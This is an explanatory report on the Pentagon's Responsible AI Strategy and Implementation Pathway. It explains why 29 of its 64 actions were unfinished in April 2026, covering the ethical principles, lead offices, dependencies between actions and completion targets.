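# The Pentagon's Responsible AI plan: why 29 of its 64 actions were unfinished in April 2026

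## What does the Pentagon mean by Responsible AI, and who carries it out?

In April 2026 the US Department of Defense (DOD) had yet to complete 29 of the 64 actions in its plan to apply its ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this on 14 October 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the policy DOD calls Responsible AI.

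The Department of Defense (DOD), often called the Pentagon, set out its plan in the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 (the Pathway). DOD and GAO call the plan's 64 actions "lines of effort". The count of 29 unfinished actions comes from DOD's own documentation and also appears in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). DOD now also uses the name Department of War, a secondary designation under an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

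GAO (2026) describes itself in its AI strategy as a legislative branch agency, so it is outside the department whose records it examined. It can question officials and make recommendations, but it cannot order DOD to follow them. When DOD has not fully carried out earlier recommendations on AI, GAO has suggested that Congress consider directing the department to act. The Senate asked for this review in a report accompanying the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill.

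DOD defines AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, so the term covers office software as well as weapons. Maven, one of the department's best-known AI projects, dates from 2017. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps military commands find them and direct analysts to unusual activity. DOD calls a specific situation in which it uses AI, such as automatic target recognition, a "use case". Responsible AI is the department's approach to designing, developing, deploying and using all such systems in line with its AI Ethical Principles, to make them trustworthy.

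### The five ethical principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, proposed five ethical principles for AI and explained its reasoning in a long supporting document to *AI Principles*. Secretary Mark Esper adopted a revised version in February 2020, which the department announced in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The five principles, called responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, cover both combat and non-combat functions.

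"Responsible" means that DOD personnel are to exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The Board was particularly concerned about systems that might react to an adversary's systems faster than a commander could follow. It suggested safeguards modelled on the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit a set threshold. For a military system, these could be limits on the type or amount of force it may use, or several layers of authorisation before an operation.

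"Equitable" means that DOD takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The Defense Innovation Board avoided the word "fair" because the department does not want its fights to be fair, and it expected the principle to matter more outside combat than in it. For example, a model that selects service members for promotion may well repeat any bias in the past promotion records it was trained on. DOD would therefore have to check the data, and people who disputed the model's evaluation of them would need a means of redress. The Board considered some deliberate bias justified, such as a targeting system that picks out enemy combatants and not civilians.

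To make a system "traceable", DOD has to ensure that the relevant personnel understand the technology, how it was built and how it operates, and that others can audit the methods and data. For a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage, this would require a record of where the training images came from, when they were collected and what uses they suit, as well as a log of who used the model in the field and for what purpose. The Board noted that this could be difficult for small systems at the front line, which may have little capacity to store the data a later review would need.

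A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DOD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Under this principle, a unit could not take a target-recognition system that had passed its tests in open desert into a city without new tests. The Board acknowledged that the department's established test methods are insufficient for some machine-learning systems, notably those that go on learning after deployment, partly because their domain of use can be very hard to define. It also wanted the degree of assurance to vary with the stakes, from little or none where no one's life, well-being or property is at risk to a high level where lives depend on the system.

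The "governable" principle rests on the Board's assumption that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. Engineers must design them to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and someone must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves as it shouldn't. For example, an autonomous drone that strayed from its assigned area would need a shut-off that still worked, presumably even if its ordinary communications had failed.

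Esper's version weakened the Board's wording in some places and broadened it in another. The Board had wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the adopted text omits outcomes. The department undertook to minimise unintended bias, rather than avoid it as the Board had proposed. It also dropped the Board's reference to automated as well as human shut-off. However, the Board would have required only "technical experts" to understand a system, and the department extended this to all "relevant personnel", which could include commanders and operators.

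Even so, a programme manager could not do much with five sentences of this kind, which left open how much judgment is appropriate and who decides that the testing is enough. The Board itself had warned that the principles would apply differently to different use cases and that some might override others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argued in *A Common Language for Responsible AI* that the principles had advanced DOD's thinking but were not quite sufficient to guide everything from development to acquisition to operations.

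### The 2021 memorandum and its six tenets

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks tried to supply what was missing in a memorandum of 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. She reaffirmed the five principles and directed the department to build them into its structures and culture as well as its technology. She also set out six priority areas, or "foundational tenets", and the Pathway later grouped its actions under them.

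| Tenet | What Hicks directed DOD to do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Set up oversight and accountability within each part of DOD and across the whole; state policy clearly and create incentives to adopt Responsible AI |
| Warfighter trust | Educate and train the people who use AI; build a framework for testing systems that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
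| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Develop tools, policies and guidance for applying Responsible AI throughout the acquisition of an AI product, with attention to risk |
| Requirements validation | Write Responsible AI into the formal requirements for AI systems, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves |
| Ecosystem | Work with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and promote international norms |
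| Workforce | Recruit, train, equip and retain people who understand Responsible AI |

The principles describe how AI systems and the people in charge of them should behave, while the tenets cover the parts of the department that would have to change for this to happen. Making a target-recognition system reliable, for example, involves most of the tenets. If the requirements, which formally state what the system has to do, do not include a standard of reliability, the contractor may have no obligation to meet one. The programme office needs guidance on how to test against that standard during acquisition, and trained staff to carry out the tests. Operators need to learn where the system works and where it does not, and they need a way to report errors. An oversight body has to be able to stop the project if the results are poor. Work with allies matters less for this system, though it might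 matter more if their forces also used it. A gap at any of these points could leave the principle without effect, even if every official involved agreed with it.

Hicks put a Responsible AI Working Council in charge of planning this work. Its members were colonels, navy captains or civilians of equivalent rank from the military departments, the Joint Staff and a range of Pentagon offices. The Council was to write the Pathway, with practical actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. Hicks allowed 150 days for the final version, until late October 2021, but signed it in June 2022, about eight months later.

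The memorandum states that the department "will" implement Responsible AI in accordance with the tenets, but the tenets are not rules, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review. In an interview for NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she described the document as "a memo, right, at the end of the day," rather than a department instruction, the more formal kind of document in which DOD sets out standing policy. She said the department has signalled that its staff should implement the tenets, and that people who build AI tools at the Pentagon understand them to be important. An official who neglects a tenet therefore goes against the department's stated policy but may not be breaking a regulation.

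### Who does the work

When Hicks wrote her memorandum, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which DOD had set up in 2018 as its central AI organisation, coordinated Responsible AI. In 2022, at about the time the Pathway appeared, the department replaced the Center with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who took over the policy. "CDAO" refers to both the officer and the office. The officer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department placed the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

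CDAO officials told GAO that responsibility for the Pathway is "federated", meaning that the centre provides policy and guidance and the components carry them out. A component is any organisation within DOD, such as a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency. The CDAO leads on all AI adoption, including Responsible AI and the ethical principles. It has primary responsibility for overseeing policy on how DOD develops and deploys AI, and it provides services such as training. Components have their own actions under the Pathway and must find their own money, staff and expertise to carry them out. CDAO officials said one of the first actions completed was for each component to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, who supports the rest of the work there.

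This split makes sense because a central office in Washington is unlikely to know enough about submarine sonar or satellite imagery to say what adequate testing would look like in each, and the people who do know work in the components. But it makes the CDAO depend on organisations whose budgets it does not set. The CDAO may publish good guidance on testing and still see no change in a weapons programme if the service concerned assigns nobody to apply it. A component can also be willing to act when the central guidance is late.

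GAO identified three offices within the CDAO with significant roles. The Responsible AI Division is most directly concerned with the Pathway. Officials said its task was to accelerate the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to reduce policy and regulatory barriers. These aims could conflict, since a programme may see a test it must pass before fielding a system as a barrier.

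The Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy, in line with guidance from the executive branch. It uses what officials call policy "sandboxes", in which staff from several agencies compare an AI use case with current DOD policy to find gaps, risks, and safety or performance problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect and share lessons from the use of Responsible AI tools and practices across the department to inform policy. Officials mostly described what both branches plan to do rather than work they had finished.

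### The argument that trust speeds adoption

DOD presents Responsible AI as a way to speed up AI adoption. In GAO's summary of the Pathway's reasoning, Responsible AI fosters trust and accuracy, which overcome the uncertainty and hesitancy that slow adoption. A commander who does not know when a targeting aid is likely to be wrong has good reason to leave it switched off or have people redo its work by hand, and the department then gains little from a system it has paid for. Test evidence and training in the system's limits give that commander grounds for relying on it where it performs well. The CDAO's 2022 announcement of the plan, *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey*, calls Responsible AI "a journey to trust" and quotes Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, denying that the department had to choose between advanced technology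 and its values.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a part of DOD that works with commercial technology companies, has offered a somewhat different reason. According to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, the unit's guidelines for its own programmes are meant to speed up projects from the start by clarifying goals, aligning expectations and acknowledging risks and trade-offs. This planning saves time whatever users think of the product, because a team that agrees early on what a system is for is less likely to have to rebuild it later.

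Both arguments are plausible, but they are predictions about how people and projects behave, and the CDAO's announcement includes no measurements to support them. Testing and training should help if reluctance among users is holding AI back, but further review could add to the delay if users already want the tools and are waiting for approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, evidently thinks the approval process is the obstacle. In a speech that month, reported by NPR, he complained of staffing and committee cycles lasting months and years, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment.

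Each side may well be right about some systems. An intelligence analyst may distrust a tool that nobody has explained, while a logistics office may wait a year for permission to use one it understands well. But a policy that DOD justifies mainly by speed is vulnerable if its leaders come to think they can go faster without it. In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board gave another reason for the principles, arguing that a military advantage gained at the expense of the country's democratic values would be self-defeating. That argument would hold even where the safeguards cause delays.

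## What are the 64 actions?

The Responsible AI Working Council turned Hicks's tenets into a plan by giving each tenet a goal and two to four numbered headings. It listed 64 actions under these 16 headings and numbered them by position. Action 2.1.3, for example, is the third action under the first heading of the second tenet.

The 64 actions are the lowest-level items in the plan, and each pairs a task with the office responsible for it. The Department of Defense (2022) used the label "line of effort" for both the actions and the headings above them, so counting everything with that label gives 80.

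| Tenet | Headings | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1.1 oversight and accountability; 1.2 tools and knowledge-sharing; 1.3 strategic planning; 1.4 reviews of warfighting systems | 16 |
| Warfighter trust | 2.1 testing; 2.2 feedback, documentation and training | 10 |
| Product and acquisition | 3.1 purchasing tools; 3.2 managing risk during development | 9 |
| Requirements | 4.1 risk in the joint requirements process; 4.2 writing requirements that can be tested | 4 |
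| Ecosystem | 5.1 other agencies and Congress; 5.2 industry, universities and civil society; 5.3 allies | 12 |
| Workforce | 6.1 talent management; 6.2 training; 6.3 networks and professional development | 13 |
| Total | 16 headings | 64 |

The number of actions under a tenet is a poor measure of the work involved. Action 5.3.3 is a single international workshop on AI ethics, safety and trust in defence. Action 2.1.3 is an AI test range linked to components' existing test sites, and a central store of testing tools. Each counts as one of the 64, although the test range presumably needs far more money and engineering.

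The actions also vary in precision. Diane Staheli, who ran Responsible AI at the CDAO, said in CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022) that it was important to be "extremely specific" about the actions needed to put the principles into practice. Several actions are that specific, with lists of what a toolkit must contain. Others are vague. Action 1.1.7 is to update the department's AI governance framework, with no indication of what should change, and action 2.1.6 is to continue research into emerging AI topics, with three examples.

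The Pathway also contains instructions that are not among the 64 numbered actions. For example, it made the Working Council permanent and directed it to formalise its role through a charter, but DOD could complete all 64 actions without the council having a charter.

### The actions under each tenet

The governance actions mostly concern who oversees AI and what information they have. Under 1.1.6, the components' Responsible AI leads identify and publicize ways for users and developers to report concerns about how DOD is applying the ethical principles. An analyst who thought an imagery tool was missing certain vehicles would then know whom to tell. Under 1.2.4, the same leads report all their AI activities to the CDAO for a department-wide inventory, including budget lines, future funding and the names of any industry or university partners. Under 1.4.2, the Under Secretary of Defense for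 Policy is to add guidance on the ethical principles to Directive 3000.09, DOD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, along with any further information that senior officials would need when they review a weapon.

Most of the warfighter trust actions are about testing. Action 2.1.1 requires the CDAO to develop a framework that sets out how to test a system throughout its life and how testers should document the results. Action 2.1.2 is a toolkit that must include practical guidance for programme managers and testers, templates for test plans, a library of metrics, and tools that detect when a model is degrading or under attack. Action 2.2.3 calls for guidance on who monitors a system's performance after it enters service and how operators report a change in its behaviour, such as a target-recognition tool beginning to miss vehicles when the season changes.

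The main product and acquisition action is 3.1.1, the Acquisition Toolkit, a set of standard wording and criteria for buying AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's long-awaited 'Responsible AI' pathway highlights flexibility, 'trust'* singled out its model contract clauses. One provides for government testing that is independent of the vendor, and another for immediate remedies if DOD cannot use the product in line with its principles. The Product Toolkit in 3.2.1 is for the people who build and manage AI systems. It includes the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, project templates, and data cards and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a dataset or model contains and what it is suitable for. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (November 2023) described a toolkit of that name as a key deliverable of the Pathway. Action 3.1.3 concerns intellectual property. DOD wants to keep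 enough rights over data and design to avoid depending on one supplier and to oversee how it uses the system.

Only four actions fall under requirements. In 4.1.1, the Joint Staff drafts a memorandum on how the process for setting joint military requirements must change. The memorandum is for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who approve those requirements. Action 4.2.1 is a repository of AI requirements that programmes can reuse. For example, if one service had written a testable standard for recognising vehicles at a given range and in poor light, another could start from that wording. The CDAO also has to maintain a separate repository, under 1.2.2, of examples of AI use and the lessons from them.

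The ecosystem actions involve organizations outside the department. Under 5.1.2, the CDAO and others coordinate regularly with the AI ethics team of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so that the military and the intelligence agencies apply their separate sets of principles in compatible ways. Under 5.2.1, DOD sends the White House a ranked list of gaps in Responsible AI research, hoping that civilian agencies will fund work on them. Action 5.1.4 is a legislative strategy for giving Congress consistent messages and technical help. Little of this work would directly change any particular AI system, though agreement with allies on data formats and software, part of 5.3.1, could matter a good deal in a joint operation.

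The first workforce action, 6.1.1, is to create a way to track who understands AI, for instance through standard codes in personnel records. Without one, a commander who needs somebody to evaluate a model may not know that a qualified officer works nearby. Action 6.1.3 would create career fields for military personnel who mainly do AI work, and covers their eligibility for promotion. Under 6.2.1, the CDAO develops a standard curriculum for the AI workforce at every level of seniority, on subjects such as the limits and security of AI.

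### What it would take to complete an action

Many of the actions require a product that DOD can finish and publish, such as the CDAO's testing framework in 2.1.1. Anyone checking progress can look for the document. But the framework is meant to include guidance on turning the principles into statements that testers can check for common technologies and missions, and a thin first version might contain little of this. Completion can also be hard to judge for the toolkit in 2.1.2, because it has four parts and the CDAO could finish only three. And a published framework does not show that any programme has used it.

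Other actions are continuing duties. They include the yearly reports in 1.2.1, in which components describe their best examples of AI use, the ways systems have failed and how they reduced the risks. They also include coordination with the intelligence agencies in 5.1.2 and the Champions Program in 6.3.1, an annual course that builds a network of advocates for Responsible AI. At least nine of the 64 actions are of this kind. An office might reasonably call one complete once it has set up the routine, or keep it open indefinitely because the work continues. In the first case, the reporting action would still count as complete for a component that reported in 2023 and then stopped. Completion is even harder to judge for 5.1.2 because its only stated frequency is "regularly", and two meetings a year might satisfy one official and not another.

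Some actions require making something and then keeping it current. The CDAO must create and maintain the repository of examples in 1.2.2, and the security guidance in 2.1.7 needs updates as the field matures. Examples from 2022 would be of limited use to a team working with AI agents in 2026.

A few resignations could undo a completed staffing action, so a record of completion shows only that the action was complete on that date. Under action 1.1.1, the CDAO is to fully staff its Responsible AI office with people who know AI technology, policy, acquisition, workforce matters and governance. Under action 1.1.5, several oversight offices, including the DOD Inspector General, are to have suitable expertise of their own.

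A few actions only require examining a question. Action 1.4.1 is to explore whether DOD needs a review procedure to ensure that its warfighting systems are consistent with the ethical principles. The CDAO must give the Deputy Secretary a recommendation that covers gaps in existing reviews and policies, and how a new review would likely affect how quickly systems reach the field. If the CDAO recommended against a procedure, the action would be complete without creating a new safeguard. For action 6.2.5, the CDAO explores whether the AI workforce needs annual ethics training similar to the cyber awareness course that DOD staff already take. Someone who saw only "complete" beside either action could wrongly assume that the review or the course was running.

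Two actions depend on companies. Under 2.2.1, components require AI vendors and developers to provide training and documentation before a system is fielded, so that its users understand its functions, risks and potential harms. Under 2.2.2, components require designers of systems with a human-facing interface to provide traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This is close to the governable principle. A component might count such an action as complete when it adopts the rule, when its new contracts include the rule, or when vendors have delivered usable manuals and controls. Delivery matters most to an operator but is the hardest to check, and older contracts may not include the obligation.

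Other actions require adding Responsible AI to documents that exist for another purpose, such as DOD's planning guidance (1.3.2) and the military departments' AI strategies (1.3.3). The office in charge may have to wait until the document is next due for revision, and a later edition can drop the new text.

Staheli said in the CDAO interview that her team wanted to know whether its work was having an impact, as well as whether offices had completed the Pathway's tasks. Action 1.1.3 was meant to provide metrics for both, covering how far the department had adopted Responsible AI and its progress on individual actions.

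### Which offices lead the actions

The Department of Defense (DOD) named one or more lead offices for each action. According to DOD, many of the actions are complex and require input from the whole department, so it chose offices that it believed could coordinate the work. The term "lead" may suggest more control than these offices have, because they often rely on people who do not report to them.

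The CDAO is the only lead for 25 of the 64 actions, though it must coordinate with others on many of them, and it shares the lead on eight more. Components lead 15, and other Pentagon offices lead the remaining 16.

| Tenet | CDAO is the only lead | CDAO shares the lead | Components lead | Other Pentagon offices lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 6 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Warfighter trust | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
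| Product and acquisition | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Requirements | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ecosystem | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Workforce | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

A few of these placements are debatable. The CDAO appears near the end of a long list of offices responsible for the personnel tracking in 6.1.1, so that action could be counted under the other Pentagon offices, which would lower the CDAO's total from 33 to 32. The Joint Staff is formally a component, but its single action, 4.1.1, is in the last column because it concerns the department-wide requirements process. The CDAO leads about half of the plan wherever these two actions are placed.

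The CDAO also has a formal part in 13 actions that others lead, including the one on intellectual property (3.1.3), because the lead office must coordinate with it. That brings its total to 46 actions. It also receives the reports that components write under 1.2.1 and 1.2.3. Staheli described the CDAO's role as synchronising and coordinating the effort, but on these figures it was also supposed to produce much of the material itself, including the testing framework, most of the toolkits and the curriculum.

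Most of the 15 component actions are several tasks counted as one, so they make up more of the plan than their number suggests. Under 1.1.4, for example, each component develops its own metrics for the adoption of Responsible AI. If the Army and the Navy have done so but the Air Force has not, the action is partly finished, and somebody has to decide whether to record it as complete. This question doesn't usually arise for actions led by the CDAO, because a single office is responsible for a single product.

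The 16 actions in the last column are spread across several offices. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees how DOD buys and supports equipment, leads four of them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering leads three, and the Under Secretary for Policy another three. The public affairs office is responsible for a communications strategy (5.2.4) and guidance on what DOD may share about its AI without exposing operations (5.2.5). Responsible AI is a minor part of the job for most of these offices, which could make it easy to postpone.

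### How the actions depend on one another

Ten of the actions refer explicitly to another action, heading or tenet. Some of these links are weak. For example, the yearly reports in 1.2.1 should include any concerns people have raised through the channels in 1.1.6, but a component could write most of its report without them. In eight cases the link is stronger, because one office needs another piece of work before it can do its own properly.

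| Action | What it needs first | Who leads the earlier work | Who leads the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.4 Metrics for each component | 1.1.3 Department-wide metrics | CDAO | Components |
| 2.2.3 Guidance on monitoring fielded systems | 3.1.2 Ways to involve Responsible AI experts in acquisition; 3.2.2 guidance on when to use the product tools | Acquisition and Sustainment; CDAO | Components |
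| 3.2.2 Guidance on when to use the product tools | 3.2.1 Product Toolkit | CDAO, with Research and Engineering for one part | CDAO |
| 4.2.2 Matching AI requirements to test methods | 4.2.1 Repository of AI requirements | CDAO | CDAO |
| 4.2.3 Guidance on writing Responsible AI into contracts | 3.1 Purchasing tools | CDAO; Acquisition and Sustainment | Acquisition and Sustainment |
| 6.1.5 Plans to recruit missing experts | 6.1.2 Analysis of missing skills | CDAO | Components |
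| 6.2.2 Responsible AI in components' training | 6.2.1 Standard curriculum | CDAO | Components |
| 6.2.4 AI training for acquisition staff | 6.2.1 Standard curriculum | CDAO | Acquisition and Sustainment, with the Defense Acquisition University |

The CDAO leads at least part of the earlier work in every row, and in six of the eight rows another office leads the later action. A delay by the CDAO can therefore appear in the records as a delay by another office. For example, if the standard curriculum is late, the components and the people who train acquisition staff will be late in adding it to their courses, and the plan will show three unfinished actions with the same cause.

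The purchasing tools show how such a delay could affect an AI system. Suppose a service wants to buy software that recognises vehicles in drone footage. Under 3.1.1, the CDAO writes standard clauses, including ones that allow independent testing and require the vendor to supply training and documentation. Under 4.2.3, the acquisition office then explains to programme offices how to use these resources and write Responsible AI requirements into their contracts, including for systems too small to count as major programmes. The programme office can then use the clauses to obtain the manuals that 2.2.1 calls for.

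If the CDAO finishes the contract clauses a year late, the acquisition office's guidance explaining them will be late too. A military service may not wait, and could sign a contract with its own wording. That wording might well be good, but a contracting officer who has never bought AI before could leave out the right to independent tests. To add it later, the service would have to negotiate with a vendor that has already won the work and may want more money. A one-year delay at the CDAO could therefore leave the service without that right for as long as the contract runs. Testers would have to rely on the vendor's own results, and operators might receive the system without an adequate account of where it fails.

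The Product Toolkit involves a longer sequence of actions. The CDAO has to settle what the tools are (3.2.1) before it can say when programmes should use them (3.2.2). Components are to follow that guidance when they assign responsibility for monitoring systems in service (2.2.3), so both earlier steps have to come before the assignment of the people who would notice a model failing in the field.

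These dependencies are fairly loose. A component with its own experts can write a course before the standard curriculum appears and revise it later. But if each service invents its own metrics before the department-wide ones exist, the CDAO may be unable to compare the results. Components with few experts are more likely to wait, because they need central guidance more.

### Deadlines, staff and money

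The text of the actions contains few dates. The clearest is in 1.2.3, which gave components six months from the plan's approval to report to the CDAO any significant barriers, such as missing hardware, software or infrastructure for auditing AI systems. Those reports were due around December 2022, with annual updates afterwards. The reports on AI use in 1.2.1 are due at least once a year, and FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) took this to mean that components should submit the first within a year.

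FCW and Breaking Defense both reported that the plan came with estimated timelines, but these were not binding, and DOD left the lead offices to set most of the deadlines themselves. This made some sense because nobody could have known in June 2022 how long it would take to build a test range for AI, and Breaking Defense quoted the plan's warning against "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements". An office that sets its own date can take account of its staff and its other work. It can also move the date when the work slips, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the action is late. The arrangement also makes it harder to schedule actions that depend on other offices. A component can hardly choose a sensible date for 6.2.2, for example, unless it knows when the CDAO will finish the curriculum.

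GAO reported that components also had to find their own staff and money. Under action 1.1.2, their Responsible AI leads were to receive adequate authority, staffing and resources for all their duties, but the Department of Defense did not specify in that action who would provide them. The general rule seems to leave this to the component itself, which would have to take the money and people from something else. A service that had already committed its budget for the year could appoint a lead at once, perhaps by adding the title to somebody's existing job, but have no money to pay for the work.

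A few actions might have eased this. Action 1.3.2 was to put Responsible AI, including staff, tools, training and the monitoring of deployed systems, into the Defense Planning Guidance, which shapes how components plan their spending. That could have given Responsible AI leads a stronger claim on future budgets, though not on the current one. Under 3.2.4, the CDAO and the military departments were to fund new tools. Two other actions only involved looking for money. Research officials were to explore funding for a programme to develop tools with industry and universities (5.2.3), and components were to identify funding or partners for ethics training outside DOD (6.3.3).

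## How was completion counted, and how far behind was the plan?

Most lead offices set their own deadlines, so the 64 actions had no common schedule. Progress on the plan as a whole is easier to judge, because DOD counted the actions it had finished and set yearly targets for that number.

### Where the count comes from

The Senate report that prompted the review (S. Rep. 118-188) directed GAO to examine, among other things, the implementation and oversight of DOD's Responsible AI guidance. According to Bot Mutiny, the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026 and led to a 24-page question-and-answer report.

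The count of 29 is a small part of that report and does not appear among the four key takeaways on the first page. GAO's two recommendations to DOD concern a charter for the Responsible AI Working Council and staffing. Neither is about finishing the actions or changing how the department counts them.

GAO took the number from the CDAO's own documentation. It also interviewed officials and surveyed ten components about one AI use case each, but much of that evidence was about other matters. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* dates the survey to between 12 June and 14 August 2025, and the case summaries to March 2026. The survey answers could not confirm that the CDAO had finished its curriculum or that the acquisition office had written its guidance.

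Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) presents the 29 unfinished actions as a GAO finding, while Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes attribute the count to the CDAO's records, which is more accurate. An auditor who reads a list of completed tasks learns what the office believes or wishes to report, but would have to examine the toolkits and course materials to judge their quality.

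The CDAO was also assessing its own work. The Department of Defense's Pathway made it responsible for "enabling, assessing, and tracking the implementation" of Responsible AI, with support from the components. The CDAO leads or shares the lead on 33 of the 64 actions, and for the others it presumably relies on reports from the lead offices. Both the CDAO and the other offices have some reason to rate their own work generously. If they did, the true number of unfinished actions would be higher than 29.

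The records could also understate progress, because a small office may be slow to update its files and a component may finish a task without reporting it. But an office trying to look good would probably not have shown auditors a plan that was 45% unfinished, so the count is probably a fair guide to what the CDAO believed in April 2026.

### What "incomplete" could mean

Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes both report that 29 actions were incomplete, but neither lists them or defines "incomplete". The word could describe an action that nobody had started, one that lacked only a signature, or one that DOD had decided to drop.

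The definition of completion could change the result considerably. At least nine of the actions are continuing duties, such as yearly reports. If the CDAO keeps all nine open because the work never ends, even though the responsible offices are doing it, counting them as complete would raise the total from 35 to 44, or 69% of the plan. If the CDAO instead closed all nine as soon as it had set up the routines, leaving them out would lower the completion rate to 26 of 55, or 47%.

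The total could also shift by several actions depending on when the CDAO counts the 15 component-led actions as complete. The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) lists 45 major components, so a single small agency could keep an action open if the CDAO waited for all of them. If it waited only for the military services, it could close an action that dozens of other components had not begun.

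This kind of count also excludes partial work. If DOD had done half the work on each of the 29 unfinished actions, it would have done the equivalent of 49.5 actions, or 77% of the plan. A nearly finished plan can therefore have the same score as one on which work has stopped. There is still a good case for ignoring partial work, because half a testing toolkit may be useless to a tester.

### The yearly targets

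In April 2026, DOD had completed 35 of the 64 actions, or 54.7%. Bureaucracy Times compared this with a performance measure in the department's Strategic Management Plan for fiscal year 2025, which set targets for how much of the Pathway should be complete by the end of each fiscal year (30 September). The table shows the targets as whole numbers of actions.

| Date | Target | Actions needed | Shortfall of the April 2026 count |
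|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | 56% | 36 | 1 |
| 30 September 2025 | 76% | 49 | 14 |
| 30 September 2026 | 84% | 54 | 19 |

By this measure, the department in April 2026 was still one action short of its 2024 target, 18 months after the deadline. That shortfall is too small to mean much, since each action is worth about 1.6 percentage points and a more lenient reading of a single case would remove it. The shortfall against the 2025 target is much less sensitive to how actions are counted. Even if the department counted all nine continuing duties as complete, it would have 44 completed actions, five fewer than it needed by September 2025.

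Bureaucracy Times cautions that the April count was taken partway through a fiscal year, before the 2026 deadline. The deadline had passed by the time GAO published its report on 14 October, but the count was then about six months old. To meet the target, DOD needed to complete 19 actions between April and the end of September, or almost four a month. From June 2022 to April 2026, it had averaged fewer than one a month.

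The targets also show that DOD did not expect to finish the whole plan by September 2026, since the 84% target for that date left ten actions for later years. Of the 29 actions unfinished in April 2026, DOD had meant to complete 14 by September 2025 and five more by September 2026. The other ten had no target date in this series. About half of the unfinished work was therefore late on DOD's own schedule, but the targets apply only to the total, so they do not show which actions were late.

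Not all 64 actions were due, so "29 of 64 unfinished" sounds somewhat worse than it was. But the department had a fair amount of experience when it chose its targets. It published the management plan in April 2024, nearly two years after the Pathway and less than six months before the first deadline, so officials should have had a good idea of how many actions they could finish by September.

GAO's figure is for a single date, so it does not show when progress slowed. DOD could have reached the same total by steadily completing about nine actions a year, or by finishing the easier actions quickly and then stalling for a long time. If DOD met its first target and had at least 36 actions complete in September 2024, a count of 35 in April 2026 would mean that it had reopened at least one action or changed how it counted. If it missed that target, it may have kept making slow progress afterwards.

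### Are the count and the targets comparable?

The comparison assumes that the targets refer to the same 64 actions, which is slightly uncertain. The 76% target doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 64, since 48 would be exactly 75% and 49 would be 76.6%, which rounds to 77%. All three targets would be exact for a list of 25 items, with 14, 19 and 21 completed. The CDAO is the only lead for 25 of the Pathway's actions, so the targets may cover only those.

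This may well be a coincidence, since planners often choose percentages by judgment rather than calculate them from a list. Bureaucracy Times describes the measure as covering completion of the Pathway and doesn't mention a narrower group. But if the targets did apply only to the CDAO's own actions, a total that includes work by the military services and other Pentagon offices can't show whether they were met.

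DOD's published percentages are worth checking. Its fiscal 2024 performance report lists the increase in technologies the department moved into use or production across 14 critical fields as 256% in the results table and 247% in the accompanying text. The text also gives the underlying numbers, 254 transitions in fiscal 2024 and 103 the year before, which is an increase of 147%. The 247% figure is apparently the new total as a percentage of the old one, mislabeled as the increase.

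That error is unrelated to Responsible AI, and DOD easily exceeded the 5% target on any calculation. But readers can find the mistake only because the department printed the two totals. A list of the Pathway's actions with the status of each would let readers check the 54.7% figure in the same way.

According to the performance report, the CDAO's role in this reporting system includes running Pulse, DOD's official performance-tracking platform, with two other Pentagon offices. It also helps provide direction and tools on the quality and measurability of components' performance metrics. So the department already had a place to record progress on Responsible AI.

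### Two very different plans with the same score

The total counts every action equally, so the practical effect of leaving 29 unfinished depends heavily on which ones they are. Two hypothetical cases illustrate this, but they are not claims about which actions DOD had left unfinished.

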